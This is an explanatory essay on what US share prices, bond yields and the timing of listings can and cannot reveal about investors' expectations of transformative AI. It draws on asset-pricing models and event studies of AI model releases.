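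The identity also does not show how much of the revaluation was due to AI. Apple gained more than $2.5 trillion without being a leading supplier of AI, and ordinary profit growth would have raised many other share prices anyway. SpaceX develops AI, but investors were also paying for its rockets and satellites. Among new listings, only Anthropic is valued almost entirely for AI development, and it accounts for at most 5% of the combined rise.

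Just before Anthropic's listing, it and OpenAI were together worth about $2.75 trillion as private companies, or about 4% of the value of the S&P 500. Incumbents' share prices already included part of that value, because Amazon and Alphabet owned stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after its reorganisation in October 2025.

Unlike the incumbents in the good-news account of the 1970s, some of the largest incumbents after 2022 owned stakes in potential competitors and sold them computing power, and these incumbents' shares rose. The fall in software shares was the nearest equivalent to 1973-74, but it was half as deep and lasted months instead of a decade.

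The 1990s are a closer match, because shares in Microsoft, Cisco and Intel soared along with those of the entrants. But dot-com firms went public young and raised about $33 billion from public investors in their peak year. Anthropic alone raised $119.5 billion, and four incumbents planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. More of the cost of building AI therefore falls on shareholders of established companies, many of whom bought in before ChatGPT existed.

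## What share prices can and cannot say about transformative AI

US share prices rose steeply after 2022, but the rise alone doesn't show whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes growth, work and profits at least as much as electricity or computers did. Investors could have paid these prices whether they expected only better software or an upheaval that leaves most people worse off.

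### Why a rise or a fall can mean several things

A stock market can fall on good news about technology, as Hobijn and Jovanovic argued about 1973-74, because the firms that will exploit it may not have listed yet. In April 2026 Blockworks' newsletter *Friday Charts* applied their theory to AI and concluded that this time many of the winners were already listed. Its examples included cloud providers, chip makers and Caterpillar, whose gas generators power data centres and whose shares had risen 170% in a year. Gains like these had more than offset the losses of software companies. This plausibly explains why AI brought no general crash, but it also makes the market total less informative, because large gains and losses among listed firms can cancel out.

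A rising market is also hard to interpret, because investors may expect higher profits, accept a lower discount rate or overpay. Stories can also move prices. In February 2026 shares fell at about the time that Citrini, a research firm, published an imagined scenario set in June 2028, in which companies replace office workers with AI and consumer spending collapses. The economist Basil Halperin, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But he doubted that the scenario made economic sense, since somebody must receive the income from whatever the economy produces. If it did move prices, that could equally be evidence that investors overreact.

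Even well-founded optimism about AI need not raise share prices, because shareholders may not receive the gains. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that the developer that succeeds may be private, that a government may nationalise it, and that some developers may give away profits above a limit, as OpenAI had promised when they wrote. Competition can also pass the gains to customers. If AI cuts the cost of preparing a tax return from 100 to 40, and rivalry between accounting firms cuts the price by the same 60, clients gain 60 and shareholders gain nothing. And if AI kills everyone, shares are worthless, so investors who think AI will be both powerful and dangerous might pay less for them.

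Faster growth can also lower share prices by raising the discount rate. The textbook link is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ measures people's impatience, and σ measures how willingly they move spending from one year to another. People with a low σ dislike having little now and a lot later, so when they expect to be richer, they try to borrow, and the interest rate has to rise a lot before enough people want to lend. The table shows the value of a share that will pay a dividend of 1 next year, with the dividend then growing at the same rate as consumption, if ρ is 2% and there is no risk.

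| σ | Share value if growth is 1% | Share value if growth is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 20 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 100 |

The same growth news lowers the price by 40% in the top row and raises it by two-thirds in the bottom row. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists often assume a σ below one, while financial economists typically assume a σ above one. Economists therefore disagree about whether faster growth raises the average share price.

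### Likelihood and timing

Suppose an observer somehow knew that a fall in incumbents' shares came only from fear of AI. The fall still wouldn't reveal how likely investors thought the threat was or how soon they expected it. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies, though it borrows the discount factor b = 0.96 from Hobijn and Jovanovic. If incumbents lose all their profits after T years with probability p, and otherwise keep them for ever, their shares fall by

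p × b^T

Many combinations of p and T produce the same 30% fall:

| Years until the profits disappear | Probability that produces a 30% fall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 37% |
| 12 | 49% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 29 | 98% |

Incumbents' share prices would fall by about 30% if investors saw a one-in-three chance of ruin within a few years, or if they were nearly sure of ruin in three decades. If incumbents would lose only part of their profits, more combinations of probability, timing and size of loss could explain the same fall. A rise in the discount rate from a little over 4% to about 6% would also produce a 30% fall, even if AI posed no threat.

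Waiting does not help much either, because the price follows the same path in every row of the table until year 5. If no further news arrives, it drifts down from 70 just after the news to about 65 four years later, as the possible loss comes closer. The rows separate in year 5, when investors who feared an early loss find out whether they were right. The price of a single year's dividends could separate them sooner. On the day of the news, a claim on the dividends of year 8 would lose 37% of its value in the five-year case and nothing in the twelve-year case. Traders can buy such claims on large share indexes, but only for about the next ten years.

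### AI shares as insurance

A high price for AI shares can also mean that investors are afraid of AI. Innovation makes existing firms less profitable and older workers' skills less valuable, and much of the gain goes to firms that do not exist yet, so investors cannot buy their shares. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), in *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns*, call this displacement risk. Investors can partly protect themselves by holding listed shares that do well when innovation speeds up. They pay more for these shares and accept lower returns, which may help explain why expensive "growth" shares have earned less on average than cheap ones. Differences in consumption between generations of households support the paper's model.

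*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Chen specified the model, and AI agents wrote the derivations, the code and most of the text. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. With the model's risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after that loss. Dividends from AI firms rise 3.2-fold, while dividends from other firms rise by only a fifth, so AI shares pay most when the household most needs the money.

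| Chance of a singularity each year | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a 20% risk that it causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Both kinds of shares become more expensive as the singularity becomes more likely, so in this model a rising market is bad news for the typical household. The risk of extinction lowers prices because insurance has no value if everyone dies. In an extension, the government taxes the owners of AI and gives the money to households. This also lowers AI share prices, because households then need less insurance. Expectations about politics could therefore move these share prices without any change in AI firms' earnings.

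The result depends on the singularity reducing the household's share of consumption. If the household kept its share, Chen's formula would give price-dividend ratios of about 9 for both kinds of shares even at a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, slightly lower than with no chance of one. The model also implies a safe real interest rate above 10%, several times the actual rate, which is why its price-dividend ratios are so much lower than those of real shares. Chen compares the model's premium with the Nasdaq Composite, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that part of the gap reflects faster earnings growth. The model shows that insurance could raise AI share prices, but doesn't measure how much it adds to their actual price.

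### The learning model applied to AI

Pastor and Veronesi's adoption model makes the opposite prediction about risk. In the model, the new technology's success makes investors richer, so its shares pay off when investors need money least. The disagreement is over whether AI's success would make the typical shareholder richer or poorer.

In October 2025 Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* applied the adoption model to AI. The column's simplest conclusion is that the valuation ratios of AI shares will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer, though it adds that the model doesn't predict when the boom will end or whether it will end badly. Share prices can rise even as these ratios fall. If a firm's profit rises from 2 to 6 a share while its price-earnings ratio drops from 50 to 25, its share price rises from 100 to 150.

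The column uses small changes in probabilities to show why such shares swing so much. A share with a dividend of $1 and a discount rate of 10% is worth $55.56 if growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9% forever. If the chance of 9% growth drops from 50% to 40%, the share's value falls by 16%, to $46.67. A modest change of opinion can therefore move the price a lot, which is a good reason not to read much into a single bad week for AI shares.

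The model's account of adoption, in which the new technology stays tiny while investors learn about it, is harder to apply. If incumbents' spending on data centres has already made AI a risk to the whole economy, AI shares should have started to fall, but chip makers' shares as a group rose steeply in 2026. Good news about profits could have outweighed the extra risk, since the model allows shares to rise until adoption is close. But observers in 2026 can't know how close adoption is, so neither a rise nor a fall would contradict the model yet.

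### What long-term interest rates add

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think real interest rates are a better guide than share prices because the prospect of either great wealth or human extinction would raise them. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Under the Ramsey rule, with ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. In January 2023 they pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

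Rates have risen since. In the Mercatus Center interview, recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. He thinks this shows that investors don't confidently expect growth of 30%, or even 10%, in the next decade or so. He also thinks growth of 5% would be hard to detect, because other forces have moved long-term rates by more than three percentage points since the pandemic.

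The evidence on past growth supports that caution. Using inflation-linked bonds from several countries, Chow and colleagues found that ten-year real rates were about 0.6 points higher for each extra percentage point of expected growth. Expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in rates, and only 1% in a much larger sample that relied on inflation forecasts. If the 0.6 figure is right, a rise in expected growth from 2.5% to 5% would add about 1.5 points to the real rate, which investors could easily mistake for the effect of a government deficit or central-bank policy.

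How much a low rate rules out also depends on how likely investors think explosive growth is. The next table illustrates this with the same rule, setting ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and normal growth at 2%. It assumes investors see some chance that growth will jump to 30% a year on a given date and stay there.

| Chance of 30% growth | Starting after | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|---|
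| None | n/a | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 5 years | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 20 years | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5 years | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 20 years | 3.0% | 5.1% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds at most about 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year yield. If growth explodes, bondholders will already be enormously rich, so the bond's payment will be almost worthless to them. But a 10% chance of an almost worthless payment lowers the bond's price by at most 10%, and that loss is spread over 30 years. A real yield of 2.75% is therefore strong evidence that investors put the chance of explosive growth below 50%, but very weak evidence that they put it below 10%.

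Bonds are better than shares for judging when investors expect growth to change, because each bond pays at a known date. The yield on a ten-year bond hardly reflects growth that starts in 20 years, so the gap between ten-year and 30-year yields contains information about that timing.

Faster growth also might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues cite work by Philip Trammell showing that new products can keep extra money valuable however rich people become. If AI produced a treatment that added 20 healthy years to life, people would have good reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues also accept that rates might not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Fear of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

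AI's effect on interest rates also depends on who receives the income. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that households with more wealth when transformative AI arrives will control more of the automated labour. Competition for that wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% before AI arrives, compared with about 3% without AI. In a later Maresca model, AI can lower rates if the losses fall on bondholders. In Chen's model, too, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity lowers the safe rate by more than two percentage points, because households save more to prepare for their losses. Low rates are therefore compatible with investors expecting an AI upheaval that makes most of them poorer.

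### How yields moved around AI news

Even if the level of interest rates is hard to interpret, changes in rates around AI news might be clearer. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how US government bond yields moved around the release of new AI models. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and the July 2026 version covers 30 release dates up to December 2025. Long-term yields fell in both versions. In the later one, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks after the release.

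To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and after allowing for the number of maturities they tested, falls this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%. The wider windows overlap heavily, since 30 of them add up to 1,830 trading days in a period of fewer than 800. By 2025 most days fell within the windows of several releases, which makes it hard to tell which news moved yields.

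They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website whose users forecast when general AI will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13, and yields fell significantly only around the 17. That pattern is harder to attribute to unrelated news. But if disappointing news simply had the opposite effect, yields should have risen around the other 13, and they did not. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news about AI. They cite a second Metaculus forecast, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040, which also rose slightly on average around those dates.

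In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, has become less likely. Changes in the odds of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because the price of ordinary bonds relative to inflation-linked bonds moved at longer maturities. Both kinds would be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should not alter their relative price.

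Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would need to have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to nearly 1.5 points, most of the normal growth in consumption per person. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid progress in AI made investors so pessimistic, and Andrews and Farboodi regard the model's assumptions as unrealistic.

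They discuss three alternative explanations. AI may move wealth towards people who own risky assets and away from bondholders, who then save more. Or it may enrich wealthy households, which save a larger part of their income and so increase the demand for bonds. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose the third in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They argue that falling yields need not mean that investors expect less growth, because faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

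The two explanations based on wealth are also hard to reconcile with share prices, which should rise if AI news makes shareholders richer. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved no more around releases than around random dates. Shares are so volatile that a moderate gain could have gone unnoticed, and some of the new wealth was in private companies. Still, the clearest market reaction to AI news was in bonds, which have no direct connection to AI, and economists don't agree on what it means. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* found that yields rose when developers released open-weight models, which makes it even harder to settle on a single explanation.

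Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, asked whether AI news could explain the rise in the natural rate, the real short-term rate investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Using four daily estimates of the rate from bond prices, they added up its changes in three-day windows around AI releases and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it.

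This is useful evidence against the popular view that hopes for AI have pushed rates up. It doesn't independently confirm the falls around releases, because Christensen and Rudebusch followed the two earlier papers in choosing dates. Investors may also learn about AI between releases, for example from data-centre spending, which already raises the demand for loans. Federal Reserve officials also disagree about the direction of the effect. Michael Barr has modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to lower costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

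### Signals that separate the explanations

Comparing several prices can distinguish between beliefs that would look the same in any single price. The directions in the table follow from the models above.

| What investors have come to believe | AI shares | Shares in firms that AI threatens | Long-term real rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make most people much richer | Unclear | Unclear | Up |
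| AI will enrich its owners at most investors' expense | Up | Up or down | Down |
| AI firms will take incumbents' customers, with little effect on growth | Up | Down | Little change |
| AI is worth more than before, because of enthusiasm alone | Up | Little change | Little change |
| All shares are riskier than they thought | Down | Down | Down or little change |

The rise in AI shares since 2022 came with higher long-term rates, which fits the top row better than the one below it. If investors had bought AI shares mainly as insurance, the fear behind those purchases should have lowered rates. But deficits could have raised rates over the same period. Around AI releases, rates fell while AI shares barely moved, which fits none of the rows well.

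A gap between exposed and unexposed sectors is more informative than the market total because anything that affects all shares equally cancels out. The gap is much better evidence when the measure of exposure is chosen before the event rather than afterwards. Hobijn and Jovanovic preferred the measure that fitted their theory, and since 2022 investors have changed their minds about whether exposure to AI helps or hurts a firm. Shares with distant profits also react more strongly to interest rates, so a fair comparison needs firms whose profits are equally far in the future.

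Betas can help to separate the insurance explanation from the adoption model. AI shares should rise when other shares fall if they are insurance, but move with other shares, and increasingly strongly, if the whole economy depends on AI's success. Beta against the whole market is misleading here because AI shares are now a large part of that market. Suppose they make up 40% of it, have a volatility of 30% a year, and are unrelated to the remaining shares, which have a volatility of 15%. Their beta against the market is still 1.6. The benchmark therefore has to leave AI shares out, much as Pastor and Veronesi measured Nasdaq against the other exchanges.

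Owners choose when to list their firms, so the timing of listings is also informative. In Jovanovic and Rousseau's model of waiting, a firm lists when it has learned enough about its technology to commit to it, so a wave of listings suggests that the technology has matured. But owners also like to sell when prices are high. Price changes after a listing are more informative. Chen attributes part of the premium on AI shares to the public's inability to buy private AI companies, so the premium should shrink as more of them list. A larger supply of shares would also lower prices that enthusiasts had pushed up. If prices fall around the end of a lock-up, a scarcity of shares is the better explanation. Anthropic's lock-up would end in May 2027 if it is of the usual length.

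The gap between long-term rates at different maturities matters more than their level. If investors came to think explosive growth was likely within ten years, the ten-year real yield should rise well above the 30-year yield. A central bank fighting inflation can produce the same pattern, but it mostly affects rates over the next few years. If the rate for years five to ten rose while shares in AI firms were outperforming those of the firms they threaten, that would be much harder to explain without transformative AI.
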